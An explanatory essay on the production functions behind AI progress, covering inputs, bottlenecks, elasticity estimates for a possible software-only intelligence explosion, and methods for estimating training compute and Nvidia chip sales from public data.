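# The inputs to AI progress: what limits them, who controls them, and why describing them helps later policy

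## What is an AI production function, and what does a baseline of its inputs record?

Progress in artificial intelligence (AI) draws on six main inputs: computing power, data, skilled people, algorithmic ideas, electricity and money. Researchers in economics and in AI governance (the study of the institutions that steer the technology) try to describe these inputs before anyone picks a policy. They record how much of each exists, how fast it grows, who holds it and which one limits the others. The resulting baseline describes the inputs at a particular date and makes no recommendations. The inputs are tied together by the production function, a concept economists use for any process that turns inputs into outputs.

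A production function is a rule that gives the amount of output for each combination of inputs. In a bakery where each oven needs one baker and turns out 200 loaves a shift, five bakers with five ovens make 1,000 loaves. A sixth oven adds nothing, because nobody is free to run it. Output is 200 times the smaller of the two numbers, so bakers and ovens are complements. Gas and electric heating are substitutes if the owner can swap one for the other. Most pairs of inputs lie somewhere between, and economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure where. Inputs are complements if it is below 1 and substitutes if it is above 1. A plain elasticity is the percentage change in output caused by a one per cent change in one input, with the others held fixed. A bottleneck is an input whose shortage makes more of the other inputs nearly useless. If the bakery has eight bakers and five ovens,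 ovens are its bottleneck.

### Two functions, and three kinds of compute

The first difficulty with AI is defining the output, because people use "AI progress" to mean either a more capable model or a better method for making models. Each has its own production function: the capability function for models and the research function for methods.

The capability function describes training. A model is a very large set of numbers, its parameters, which a computer adjusts step by step as it works through data. "Compute" is the usual word for the computing power that developing or running AI takes, and the unit for a training run is the FLOP, one floating-point operation (a single piece of arithmetic). Since every model trains towards an explicit score, the output is measurable, and Kasy (2026), in *The Means of Prediction and the Production Function of AI*, calls the function a well-defined object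 for that reason. He reports the version that researchers at Google DeepMind fitted in 2022, which has this form:

$$\text{loss} = L_0 + \frac{a}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{b}{D^{0.28}}$$

Loss is the model's error in predicting the next word, $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the amount of training text, and $a$ and $b$ are constants. $L_0$ is the error that would remain however large $N$ and $D$ became, because language is partly unpredictable. Compute enters through $N$ because the number of operations needed is roughly the parameters times the training steps. Doubling the parameters shrinks the middle term by about 21 per cent, and doubling the text shrinks the last term by about 18 per cent. If the amount of text is fixed, even an infinitely large model would still have all the error in the last term.

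That formula takes the training method as given. Changing the method is the business of the research function, and its output is a gain in algorithmic efficiency. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, define algorithmic efficiency as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability. By their simple measure, the training needed to match GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, so efficiency rose 700-fold. In words, their two functions are:

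- capability depends on algorithmic efficiency, training compute and data;
- the rate of improvement in algorithmic efficiency depends on the efficiency already reached, human researchers, the capability of AI assistants, experimental compute and inference compute.

Better algorithms produce better models, which then help to find better algorithms. Past improvements may make the next one easier to find, or harder because the easy ones have already been found. Cunningham and colleagues add a function for the wider economy, whose output pays for more compute and data.

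Compute appears in both functions, which causes most of the confusion. Training compute goes into training the models that are released. Experimental compute goes into research runs whose results nobody releases. Inference compute runs a model after training, including when the model works as a research assistant. A shortage of training compute limits the next model, and a shortage of experimental compute slows the testing of ideas. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) states explicitly that "compute" in his model of automated research means only inference compute, and he warns that the model cannot show whether a shortage of training or experimental compute would stop an acceleration.

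AI companies spend most of their compute budgets on research and development, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis that governments initiated at the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park. If so, estimates of the training compute behind released models, which are the easiest figures to find, probably miss most of the compute these companies use.

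Economists have written the research function in several ways, and each builds in different assumptions. *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (2025) treats new knowledge as output, computing as capital and the number of people in relevant occupations as labour. It uses the Cobb–Douglas form, a standard formula that sets the elasticity of substitution at exactly 1, and so assumes in advance how easily computers can replace people. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) instead estimates the elasticity from data to test whether research compute and cognitive labour are substitutes or complements. The Cobb–Douglas version also has a productivity term that no one observes directly, which includes the effects of anything the economist did not count.

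Tadepalli points out that a model which counts researchers as interchangeable units implies that enough first-year computer science students would outdo Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's original GPT models. He finds this implausible and instead divides research into tasks that complement one another, some of which AI can do. This criticism of the theory seems right, but it is a weaker objection to headcounts as a statistic, provided nobody assumes that doubling the staff doubles the research.

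### What Dafoe asked for in 2018

The request for a baseline predates most of these models. Dafoe (2018) made it in a short chapter on assessing AI progress in *AI Governance*, a research agenda from the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He named compute, talent, data, insight and money as "plausibly" the key inputs, and asked whether anyone could measure them or find useful proxies. He wanted to know their distribution and rates of change for each important company and country rather than only for the world as a whole, and was particularly interested in China, which he thought was poorly understood.

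His next step was to model progress from those measurements. The simplest method is to extend the trend in one input, such as compute per dollar. Dafoe said this requires a trend that can credibly continue and an input that maps onto outcomes that matter. His examples show how much the choice of trend matters, even among measures of compute. He cited one estimate that computing performance per dollar was doubling every three to five years, and another that the compute used in leading training runs was doubling every three and a half months. A forecaster who picked the wrong trend would have been off by a factor of ten or more in the doubling time.

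The more ambitious method was to estimate what he called the "AI production function", with compute, talent, data, investment and time as inputs. He asked how far performance scales with assets that money can buy, how quickly a newcomer can buy them, whether it could leapfrog the leaders, and where the likely bottlenecks are.

He also asked about sudden jumps, which he discussed as "overhang". An overhang is a stock of one input that lies partly idle because another is missing. If the bakery has three spare ovens, output jumps when three more bakers arrive. For AI, the missing input might be an idea. Dafoe mentioned a fairly simple change of algorithm that had produced massive improvements at Atari games, and thought it plausible that many more such changes were waiting to be found. A record of inputs can therefore be relevant to how abrupt progress will be, as well as how fast.

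Dafoe wanted the modelling to produce explicit predictions that could fail. He did not claim that it would succeed, but wrote that failed predictions would at least give researchers "hard evidence of our ignorance". In 2020 he made a separate argument about the value of such research for later decisions.

### Which inputs belong on the list?

Dafoe's five inputs are a slightly odd set, because money buys the other four and insight is also an output of the research function. Later writers drew up different lists, mostly because they wanted them for different purposes.

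*The AI Triad and What It Means for National Security Strategy*, Ben Buchanan's 2020 paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), reduces modern AI to data, algorithms and computing power. Computer scientists had long used this division, and Buchanan offered it to policymakers as a framework. His example was GPT-3, an OpenAI text generator with 175 billion parameters. Engineers assembled and filtered almost a trillion words, devised an algorithm, and ran it on powerful computers for days. The triad fits this example well, but it doesn't separately list the engineers, who did all of this work, or electricity and money. It is a good list of inputs for the capability function, where the algorithm already includes the researchers' work, but a poor one for the research function.

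Bengio and colleagues use nearly the same three inputs (compute, algorithmic advances and data) and give growth rates for them. The compute behind the most compute-intensive models has grown about fivefold a year, and training datasets about two and a half times a year. They treat people, power and capital separately, listing specialised labour among the things a developer needs, and energy and investment among the possible limits. As a result, the three drivers show how fast the inputs have grown but very little about what could stop that growth. Among their evidence gaps, they list whether energy production, chip manufacturing and capital spending can keep pace with AI development, and none of these is among the drivers.

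Kasy's list is data, compute, expertise and energy, which he calls the "means of prediction". It adds expertise and energy and omits algorithms as a separate item, though expertise presumably covers some of them. It also omits money, although he describes how much the race for scale has cost. He chose these inputs because he wants to know who decides what AI systems optimise for, and his answer is whoever controls the inputs. Ideas fit badly into an argument about ownership because they are non-rival, meaning that many people can use the same idea at once without using it up. Kasy also takes the evidence on scale to show that clever algorithm design alone could not win the commercial race.

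In June 2026 testimony published by the Hudson Institute, David Feith named talent, capital, energy, data and computing power among the factors that will decide the competition between the United States and China. These match Dafoe's five inputs, except that Feith lists energy instead of insight.

None of these lists is wrong, but a baseline for both production functions needs all six inputs. It also needs to show which inputs act through others. Money and electricity contribute mostly through compute, though money also pays salaries. An analyst who counted a company's chips, its power supply and its spending on both as separate contributions would count the same compute three times.

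### Short supply and control

Kasy writes that whoever controls the inputs controls AI. Whether that holds for a given input depends on whether it is bottlenecked, meaning that it is the bottleneck in the sense above, and whether it is controlled, meaning that an identifiable company or state can withhold it from others. Policy writing often conflates these two properties, but neither implies the other, as the example of the bakery and its suppliers shows.

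| | Someone can withhold it | No one can withhold it |
|---|---|---|
| **Bottlenecked** | An oven part with one maker and a year's waiting list | Rain for the wheat farmers during a drought |
| **Not bottlenecked** | Tap water from the town's only water company | The recipe for plain white bread |

The oven part is also a chokepoint, a stage of supply with very few suppliers and no near-term replacement. The bread recipe is non-rival, but that isn't why it belongs in its cell, because a secret recipe is also non-rival and its owner can withhold it.

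A third property, being essential, adds to the confusion. In Foreign Affairs' *The U.S. Has AI Competition All Wrong*, Buchanan observes that AI progress stops without fast processors, and concludes that advanced compute is a powerful source of leverage between nations. That may well be true, but it doesn't follow just from compute being essential. Bread can't be made without water, yet nobody can use that as leverage over a bakery with its own well. Leverage also requires that whoever holds the input can refuse to supply it, and that the buyer can't quickly find another source or do without.

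The table describes the situation before anyone acts. If the water company shuts the valve, water immediately becomes the bakery's bottleneck. The classification also depends on the user. Compute may be the bottleneck for a university group, while a frontier developer (a company that trains models at or near the highest capability of the day) is short of something else. Kasy points to this difference in saying that the race for scale has made it impossible for non-commercial groups to compete. The difference is a good reason to follow Dafoe in measuring inputs by company and country.

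### The fields of a baseline entry

A usable entry for an input therefore needs more than an amount. The two production functions and the two properties together require six fields. The right-hand column lists these fields for compute, using figures from Bengio and colleagues as of February 2026.

| Field | What the researcher records | Example: compute |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | The amount, in a stated unit | Largest training runs likely above $10^{26}$ FLOP |
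| Growth rate | Change per year, and over which years | About fivefold a year in recent years, for the most compute-intensive models |
| Holders | Who has it, and who could withhold it | One company may own 10 to 40 per cent of the world's data-centre AI chips |
| Substitutes | What a user could turn to instead | More efficient algorithms; copying a stronger model's outputs in training |
| Time to expand supply | How long new capacity takes | Three to five years for a chip factory |
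| Uncertainty | The range, and what is simply unknown | Whether investment will continue at its present level |

An input's quantity and growth show how much it has expanded so far. Whether anyone controls it depends on both who holds it and what could replace it. The time needed to expand supply determines how long the effects of a shortage or a refusal to supply it would last.

The example is rougher than it looks in the table. Its first two rows count operations in single training runs, while the third counts chips, and converting between them requires assumptions about how long the chips run and how busy they are. The example also covers experimental compute poorly. The gaps are wider for the research function. Cunningham and colleagues say the biggest unknowns include the growth of algorithmic efficiency inside the companies and how those companies divide research spending between people,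 data, experiments and inference.

The baseline needs a separate field for uncertainty because growth compounds. The studies that Bengio and colleagues rely on estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves about threefold a year, but the rate could be anywhere from twofold to sixfold. Over three years, efficiency would grow 8-fold at the low rate and 216-fold at the high rate. An entry with only the central estimate would show 27-fold growth.

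## How can one tell which input holds progress back?

A direct test would give a research team more of one input, keep the others fixed and measure how much faster the team worked. Outsiders can't run that test on an AI company, so economists infer the answer from what the companies buy, what they pay for it and how fast their models improve.

The numbers they are after are elasticities, such as the percentage gain in research from 1 per cent more experimental compute. An elasticity holds only near the present mix of inputs. To work out what happens when the mix changes a lot, economists need a formula, and the usual choice is a function with a constant elasticity of substitution:

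$$R = \left[0.5\,L^{\rho} + 0.5\,E^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho}, \qquad \sigma = \frac{1}{1-\rho}$$

$R$ is research effort, $L$ the number of researchers and $E$ the experimental compute, all starting at 1. $\sigma$ is the elasticity of substitution. When $\sigma$ is 1, $\rho$ is zero and the formula becomes $\sqrt{L \times E}$, the Cobb–Douglas form.

Suppose a company raises its researchers from 1 to 10 and keeps its compute at 1. If $\sigma$ is 0.5, then $\rho$ is −1 and the formula gives a research effort of 1 divided by (0.5/10 + 0.5/1), or 1.82. Adding more researchers shrinks only the first term. The compute term stays at 0.5, so research effort can never exceed 2. If $\sigma$ is 2, the same tenfold increase gives 4.33, and research effort can keep growing without limit as researchers are added.

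| Researchers multiplied by | Effort if σ = 2 | Effort if σ = 1 | Effort if σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.049 | 1.049 | 1.048 |
| 2 | 1.46 | 1.41 | 1.33 |
| 10 | 4.33 | 3.16 | 1.82 |
| 1,000 | 266 | 31.6 | just under 2 |

For a 10 per cent change the three columns are almost identical, so one can learn very little about $\sigma$ from a company's ordinary fluctuations. But AI systems that could do a researcher's job might multiply the research workforce a thousandfold, and the effect of a change that large depends almost entirely on $\sigma$.

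The elasticities also change. Both start at 0.5, but after the tenfold hiring with $\sigma$ at 0.5, the elasticity for researchers falls to 0.09 and the one for compute rises to 0.91, so compute becomes the bottleneck.

### What spending shares reveal

Without an experiment, elasticities are easiest to estimate from a company's budget. Suppose, for illustration, that a company spends 30 per cent of its research budget on researchers, 60 per cent on experimental compute and 10 per cent on AI assistance (inference compute used for research). Adding 1 per cent to the compute costs 0.6 per cent of the budget, and adding 1 per cent to the staff costs 0.3 per cent. If the extra compute brought more than twice the gain of the extra staff, managers could get the same research for less money by moving some spending from salaries to compute. They would stop when the extra compute brought exactly twice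 the gain of the extra staff.

Elasticities are therefore proportional to spending shares at the cheapest mix of inputs. If doubling every input also doubles research effort, the elasticities add up to 1, as the shares do, so each elasticity equals its input's spending share. Cunningham and colleagues prove this result and use it throughout. They can assume that research effort doubles because they are free to choose the scale of the index that measures it, and they put any diminishing returns into a separate term.

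The result turns a budget into a growth rate. Say staff grow 2.5-fold in a year, experimental compute 3.3-fold and AI assistance tenfold. Research effort grows by the average of these rates in logarithms, weighted by spending:

$$0.3\ln 2.5 + 0.6\ln 3.3 + 0.1\ln 10 \approx 1.22, \qquad e^{1.22} \approx 3.4$$

Research effort therefore grows about 3.4-fold a year. AI assistance accounts for a tenth of the spending but nearly a fifth of that growth. If it were 1 per cent of the spending, with the rest still split one to two between staff and compute, research effort would grow about threefold a year.

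An input can have a large share without being a bottleneck. When managers have the mix right, the last pound spent on each input adds the same amount of research. The 60 per cent share for compute shows that losing a tenth of the compute would hurt more than losing a tenth of the staff, but not that the next pound should go on compute.

The equality fails in several situations. Managers may misjudge what an input is worth, and Cunningham and colleagues say that the spending shares then reflect the company's beliefs about the input's value. The company may also be unable to buy as much as it wants at the going price, for instance because a chip maker rations its customers. An extra chip would then be worth more to the company than it costs, and the spending share would understate the elasticity. This is a serious drawback because rationing is the kind of bottleneck an analyst would hope to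 detect.

Large changes make it harder to tell which input holds progress back, even when managers are right and supply is unrestricted. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, models a laboratory that divides a fixed budget between people and machines across many complementary tasks. He shows that a small improvement in the machines speeds up progress in proportion to their share of spending. But that share falls as the machines improve, because the laboratory moves money to work that only people can do.

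His formula can be used to estimate the size of this effect. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5 and machines do half the tasks at the same cost as people, machines take half the budget, and the elasticity of progress with respect to their cost-effectiveness is initially 0.5. If machines then become 100 times as cost-effective, extrapolating from that initial elasticity suggests that progress becomes ten times as fast, since 100 to the power 0.5 is 10. In the model, it becomes 3.3 times as fast, and the machines' share of the budget drops to 9 per cent. Even perfect machines could not make progress more than four times as fast.

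### Can researchers replace compute?

The disagreement over $\sigma$ is mostly about a "software-only intelligence explosion", a runaway acceleration in which AI systems keep improving algorithms on a fixed stock of hardware. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu show that if researchers and compute are substitutes, an explosion only requires the gain from each round of improvement to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. If they are complements, fixed compute caps research effort, and an explosion would require each proportional improvement to make the next one easier to find. If that were true, a fixed human staff could have set off an explosion without any AI researchers, which Whitfill and Wu think fairly implausible.

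Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI trends, wrote that it knew of no good estimate of how strongly experiments and insight complement each other. It suggested looking to other parts of the economy, where such complementarity is common. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* quotes the passage. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* is more hopeful about advancing AI on fixed hardware. It expects limits on experiments to slow progress but finds plausible workarounds.

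Whitfill and Wu tried to measure $\sigma$ from what companies bought. A company that minimises its costs obeys

$$\ln\left(\frac{\text{research compute}}{\text{staff}}\right) = \text{constant} + \sigma \ln\left(\frac{\text{wage}}{\text{price of compute}}\right)$$

If compute becomes 1 per cent cheaper relative to staff and companies respond by using 2 per cent more of it per head, $\sigma$ is 2. Fitting this equation to 27 company-years of data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024 gave an estimate of 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, which would make researchers and compute strong substitutes.

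Researchers may need experiments close in size to the best models of the day, and those models keep growing. So in a second version, Whitfill and Wu replaced the amount of research compute with the number of frontier-sized experiments it could support. In practice, this meant adding training compute to the equation. The estimate fell to −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value for perfect complements.

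The same purchases can support both answers because compute can be priced by the operation or by the experiment. Over the period, companies put a growing share of their spending into compute. The price of a single operation fell steeply compared with wages, so compute looks like a substitute for labor, since companies spent a larger share on it as it became cheaper. But a frontier-sized experiment used so many more operations each year that its price rose faster than wages. Measured that way, companies spent a larger share on compute even as it became more expensive, so they seem unable to do without it.

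Neither version is convincing. Whitfill and Wu point out that if raw compute were the right input, adding training compute should not have changed the estimate, but the estimate changed completely. The version with frontier experiments has worse data. They had no yearly figures for research compute, so they set it at one third of training compute for every company in every year, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024. The number of frontier-sized experiments each company could run is therefore constant in their data, so they can't learn much about its effect.

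The other data are rough too. The staff counts include operations and product employees, and many of the wages come from job adverts and salary websites. Whitfill and Wu report that their checks did not change the results qualitatively, which seems generous for the raw-compute version. Its estimate was 1.49, with a standard error of 0.67, using data from 2020 onwards, and 0.89 using a different calculation of compute prices. Neither estimate is statistically distinguishable from 1, the borderline between substitutes and complements.

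Better evidence would have to come from inside the companies. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experimental compute, perhaps using AI labour instead of people to save money. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. The survey seems worth doing, but doubling is too small a change to ask about. In the example above, doubling the researchers raises effort by 46 per cent if $\sigma$ is 2 and by 33 per cent if it is 0.5, and few managers could guess that precisely. Asking about ten times the researchers would separate the two cases much better.

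### Is the feedback loop strong enough?

Cunningham and colleagues call the estimates of $\sigma$ inconclusive and try to do without them. They ask whether a more capable model currently speeds up research enough to keep progress accelerating while human labour and compute stay fixed. They need only today's elasticities to answer this.

Imagine that algorithmic efficiency rises by 1 per cent. If the pace of discovery rises by more than 1 per cent as a result, the growth rate of efficiency goes up and the acceleration sustains itself. If it rises by less, the growth rate falls. Cunningham and colleagues rearrange this into a product of three quantities:

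$$\text{return to research} \times \text{effort response} \times \text{capability response} > 1$$

- The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort, over a period when both were steady. It already allows for ideas getting harder to find.
- The effort response is the proportional rise in research effort from one more unit of model capability.
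- The capability response is the number of units of capability gained when algorithmic efficiency rises.

Cunningham and colleagues set the return to research at 1, because they estimate that both efficiency and effort roughly tripled each year. They measure capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Models gain about 6.5 points each time training compute grows 2.7-fold (one unit in natural logarithms), and they assume that an equal gain in algorithmic efficiency has the same effect. The effort response must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent per point. This means that each doubling of algorithmic efficiency must improve models enough to more than double research effort.

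They have almost no direct evidence for the effort response, so they make a rough estimate. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when it was not clear that AI benefited engineers at all. More recently, Anthropic staff surveyed for the Claude Mythos Preview system card (the company's report on that model) said that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point. The gain over those 16 points would have had to be nearly twelvefold to reach the threshold.

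These figures suggest that AI progress is not yet sustaining its own acceleration, but they are uncertain. The fourfold gain is self-reported, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high. It also measures help with people's work, which is only part of research, and the survey comes from a different model's system card than the index score. These problems suggest that the true average is below 9 per cent. But this average covers more than a year, and the latest point of capability may well be worth more than the earlier ones.

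The threshold is at least as uncertain. The tripling of efficiency comes from a 2024 estimate for pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a large amount of text. Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate of tenfold a year for all stages of development. If tenfold is right and effort still triples, the return to research is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to 7 per cent, below the 9 per cent they calculate. Faster growth in effort raises the threshold, to 17 per cent if effort grows 3.4-fold, as in the illustration above, and efficiency triples. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding assistance had grown 100-fold in six months, so recent effort may have grown faster than threefold.

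Their own reasoning about spending shares gives a much lower effort response. If managers spend sensibly, the effort response should equal the share of research spending that goes to AI assistance, multiplied by a measure of how easily better models can substitute for more copies of a model. Cunningham and colleagues put that measure between 0.15 and 0.3, based on old and imperfect data. With a 10 per cent share, the effort response is between 1.5 and 3 per cent per point. To reach 9 per cent, AI assistance would have to take up at least 29 per cent of research spending, and to cross the 15 per cent threshold it would need more than half. Either the fourfold gain is badly overstated or the old data no longer apply, and both could easily be true.

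A deeper problem is the assumption that better algorithms work like more training compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence from Gundlach and colleagues that algorithmic gains have been much larger in big training runs than in small ones. In the extreme case, a better algorithm would add nothing until the company had enough compute to use it, and progress that was speeding up on fixed hardware would stall.

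It could also stall because AI helps with only some of the work. If two processes each use half of the compute and AI cuts one of them to almost nothing, overall efficiency only doubles. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, found something similar when it had AI agents try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents made cheap gains at first, but performance levelled off once a run had cost a few thousand dollars. This result comes from a single run, so it is suggestive at best.

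Identifying the input that holds progress back depends heavily on missing figures, so Cunningham and colleagues list data they think companies could feasibly make public. Their main requests follow.

| Quantity | What outsiders have now | What companies could publish |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic efficiency | Estimates from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year | Training compute of models released since 2024 |
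| Researchers | Total headcounts | Staff by seniority, with researchers and engineers separate |
| Experimental compute | Rough shares of compute at a few companies | Spending by year and by type of research |
| AI assistance | No spending data | Spending by year and by type of research |
| Total research spending | Estimates from public filings, with no series over time | Yearly totals and an index of input prices |
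| Effect of better models | Self-reported productivity gains | Randomised trials of weaker and stronger models |

The row on AI assistance looks the most valuable for this calculation, because the share it records affects both the growth of research effort and the check on the effort response. For a related measure, Anthropic sorted its model research into 378 kinds of task, weighted them by staff time and rated how far each one is automated. But Tadepalli notes that it published only aggregate shares, so nobody outside the company can use the individual ratings.

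### Two ways for AI research to stall

In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026), Tadepalli splits what Cunningham and colleagues call capability into two parts. Tadepalli uses "capability" for the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and "efficiency" for how much work a unit of inference compute yields on the tasks AI already does. This efficiency differs from the training-based algorithmic efficiency above. With fixed compute and staff, progress can accelerate only if both capability and efficiency improve fast enough.

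Suppose a company has enough compute to run 1,000 AI researchers. If AI comes to need less compute but learns no new tasks, the company soon has 100,000 of them, all waiting for people to finish the parts that only people can do. If AI learns new tasks but needs as much compute as before, the same 1,000 have to cover more work. Either way, research effort hits a limit, and the slower of the two improvements determines how fast it can grow.

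Tadepalli gives each one a ratio that must exceed 1. For efficiency, the ratio is the growth rate of efficiency divided by that of research staff, which he estimates at 1.07, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.45 to 2.52. For capability, he starts from METR's time horizon, the length of task (measured by how long a skilled person takes) that a model completes half the time. He then estimates how research work divides between short and long tasks, and concludes that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 per cent of the work left to people. That gives a ratio of 3.45, with an interval from 0.60 to 8.22.

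The 60 per cent figure is shaky because it rests on 15 tasks of more than four hours. Fitting the same curve to tasks of more than one hour lowers it to about 30 per cent. The capability ratio would then be about 1.4, which still supports Tadepalli's view that efficiency is the likelier bottleneck. He also drew values for all the uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times, from ranges based on published estimates. Efficiency had the lower ratio in 80 per cent of the draws, and both ratios exceeded 1 in 49 per cent, though he cautions that the 49 per cent is not the probability of an explosion.

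A ratio of 1.07 sounds more favourable to acceleration than Cunningham and colleagues' result, in which the 9 per cent is only about 0.6 of the 15 per cent required. Much of the difference could come from what counts as research input. Tadepalli's baseline counts only staff, which grows about 2.4-fold a year. He also reports a version that includes experimental compute, in which inputs grow about 3.2-fold a year. That lowers the efficiency ratio to 0.8, so the condition fails. Whether the condition holds again depends on experimental compute, which Whitfill and Wu couldn't measure and Tadepalli leaves out of his model.

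The paper changes which data seem worth asking for first. Learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about whether the draws produce an explosion, compared with 24 per cent for all the other inputs together. The training compute data that Cunningham and colleagues request are only a proxy for that rate. A company could help more by publishing how much inference compute each new model needs to complete the same set of research tasks.

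### Prices, queues and idle equipment

People who buy chips or run data centres look at prices, waiting lists, delivery dates and idle equipment, and rarely estimate elasticities. Checking these signs is quicker than estimating a production function and takes far less data, but each sign can mislead.

A rising price suggests that buyers want more than sellers can supply, but it has to be the price of the right thing. In the years that Whitfill and Wu studied, the falling price of a computing operation suggested that compute was becoming more plentiful, even as the experiments that researchers may have needed became more expensive. A price can also rise because a dominant seller has raised its margin, and a long contract can keep a price low well after a shortage has begun.

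Queues form when sellers don't raise prices enough to prevent them, so a steady price with a growing queue may mean a worse shortage than a high price with no queue. Queues are also easy to inflate. A baker who fears a shortage of ovens might order one from each of three makers and cancel two later. Until then, the makers' books would show demand for three ovens when the baker wants one.

Long delivery times can reflect how long something takes to make. If an oven always takes a year to build, a year's wait is not evidence of scarcity, but a longer wait than usual is. Even then, the bottleneck may be further back in the supply chain, for example if the oven maker has spare workers and floor space but is waiting for thermostats.

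The most direct sign that an input is holding progress back is that the inputs it works with sit idle, like the bakery's ovens with nobody to run them. But a company may install equipment early because it expects to hire, or keep some in reserve for busy weeks. Unused chips could be waiting for electricity, or they could be too old to be worth running. A lack of idle equipment also proves little, because a manager who knows that bakers are scarce won't buy extra ovens.

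An analyst learns more when the supply of the suspected input jumps for an outside reason, such as a new factory opening. If idle equipment starts up and output rises soon afterwards, that input was probably the bottleneck. If a queue soon forms for another input, relieving the first shortage has exposed a second one.

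## How are inputs measured when companies do not publish them?

Finding idle chips requires knowing how many chips there are, but AI companies rarely publish such figures. Outsiders estimate them from things that are harder to keep private, such as released models, suppliers' accounts and the cooling equipment outside data centres. Many public estimates come from Epoch AI. Economists, including Cunningham and colleagues, use its data, so one error in the data can affect several papers.

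### Counting the operations in a training run

The most direct way to estimate training compute is to count operations. Text enters a language model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more operations. The total is six:

$$\text{training compute} \approx 6 \times \text{active parameters} \times \text{training tokens}$$

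The formula counts only active parameters because many recent models send each token through only part of the network. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, reported that its open model Kimi K2 has 32 billion active parameters, out of about a trillion in total, and was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens. The formula therefore gives 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Using all the parameters would give a figure about 30 times too high.

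Even with the right inputs, the formula is only approximate. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the guide to its database of models, gives a layer-by-layer count of 7.0 × 10¹⁸ FLOP for the 2017 model that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models. That model had 213 million parameters and processed 7.5 billion tokens, so the formula gives 9.6 × 10¹⁸, nearly 40 per cent too high. Almost a third of the parameters are in tables that turn words into numbers, which takes hardly any arithmetic. In large models these tables are a much smaller share of the total. The formula also omits the arithmetic needed to compare tokens with one another, which grows with the length of the text. And a token count for pretraining leaves out any later training.

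The alternative is to start from the hardware:

$$\text{training compute} = \text{chips} \times \text{peak speed} \times \text{utilisation} \times \text{time}$$

Utilisation is the fraction of the chips' peak speed that a real run achieves, typically 30 to 50 per cent in large runs. OpenAI wrote that training iGPT-L, a version of its image model ImageGPT, took the equivalent of about 2,500 days on a single V100, an older Nvidia chip. Epoch AI estimated that this came to 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP, assuming 30 per cent utilisation and a number format in which the chip can do 125 trillion operations a second. At 50 per cent utilisation, the estimate would be 1.35 × 10²² FLOP. Developers seldom report utilisation, and Epoch had utilisation estimates for only 22 models when it analysed what had driven the growth of training compute. Epoch therefore prefers to count operations when it can.

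Some developers reveal too little for either method. In those cases, Epoch fits curves relating benchmark scores to training compute, using models for which it knows both, and estimates the new model's compute from its scores. This would overestimate the compute used by a developer with unusually good algorithms, so Epoch tries to limit the error by comparing models of similar algorithmic efficiency. Epoch also warns against using these estimates to study how compute affects benchmark scores, which would be circular because the estimates already assume a relationship between the two.

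Each entry in the database has a confidence label. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog*, the labels have stood for 90 per cent intervals since June 2024. The last column below converts these intervals into years of growth, at the fivefold annual rate that Bengio and colleagues give for the most compute-intensive models.

| Label | Typical case | Possible error either way | Equivalent growth |
|---|---|---|---|
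| Confident | Developer reports the figure, or leaves out only utilisation | 3-fold | 0.7 years |
| Likely | Developer leaves out something with a larger effect, such as the number format | 10-fold | 1.4 years |
| Speculative | Training time and hardware come from second-hand reports | 31-fold | 2.1 years |

Epoch puts its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-4 in the last group. The top of the interval for such a model is almost a thousand times the bottom, so the estimate is nearly useless for ranking two rival models from the same year. Such estimates are more useful for measuring a trend across hundreds of models over a decade, provided the errors aren't all in the same direction.

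### From revenue to chips

Nvidia, the largest seller of AI chips, reports its revenue from them every quarter but not how many it sold. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for chip sales splits this revenue between chip models, mostly using what Nvidia tells investors, and then divides each model's revenue by an estimated price to estimate how many were sold.

An estimate of chip sales based on revenue depends heavily on the assumed price per chip. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that by October 2025 the company had sold 4 million chips of its Hopper generation outside China for $100 billion, which works out to $25,000 each. Epoch attributes about $126 billion of revenue to the same chips. That is equivalent to about 5 million chips at $25,000 each, or 4.2 million at $30,000.

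Epoch's full model gives 4.3 million Hoppers, against Huang's 4 million, and 2.54 million chips from the next generation, Blackwell, against his 3 million. The Hopper result is weaker confirmation than it looks, because Epoch had adjusted its prices partly to fit Huang's figures. Epoch AI's *Changelog* for the chip data describes another adjustment in January 2026, when Epoch fixed a bug that had made some prices too high, found that its Hopper count now exceeded Nvidia's, and raised its price assumptions to compensate. The Blackwell estimate is closer to a real test, and it was about 15 per cent below Huang's figure.

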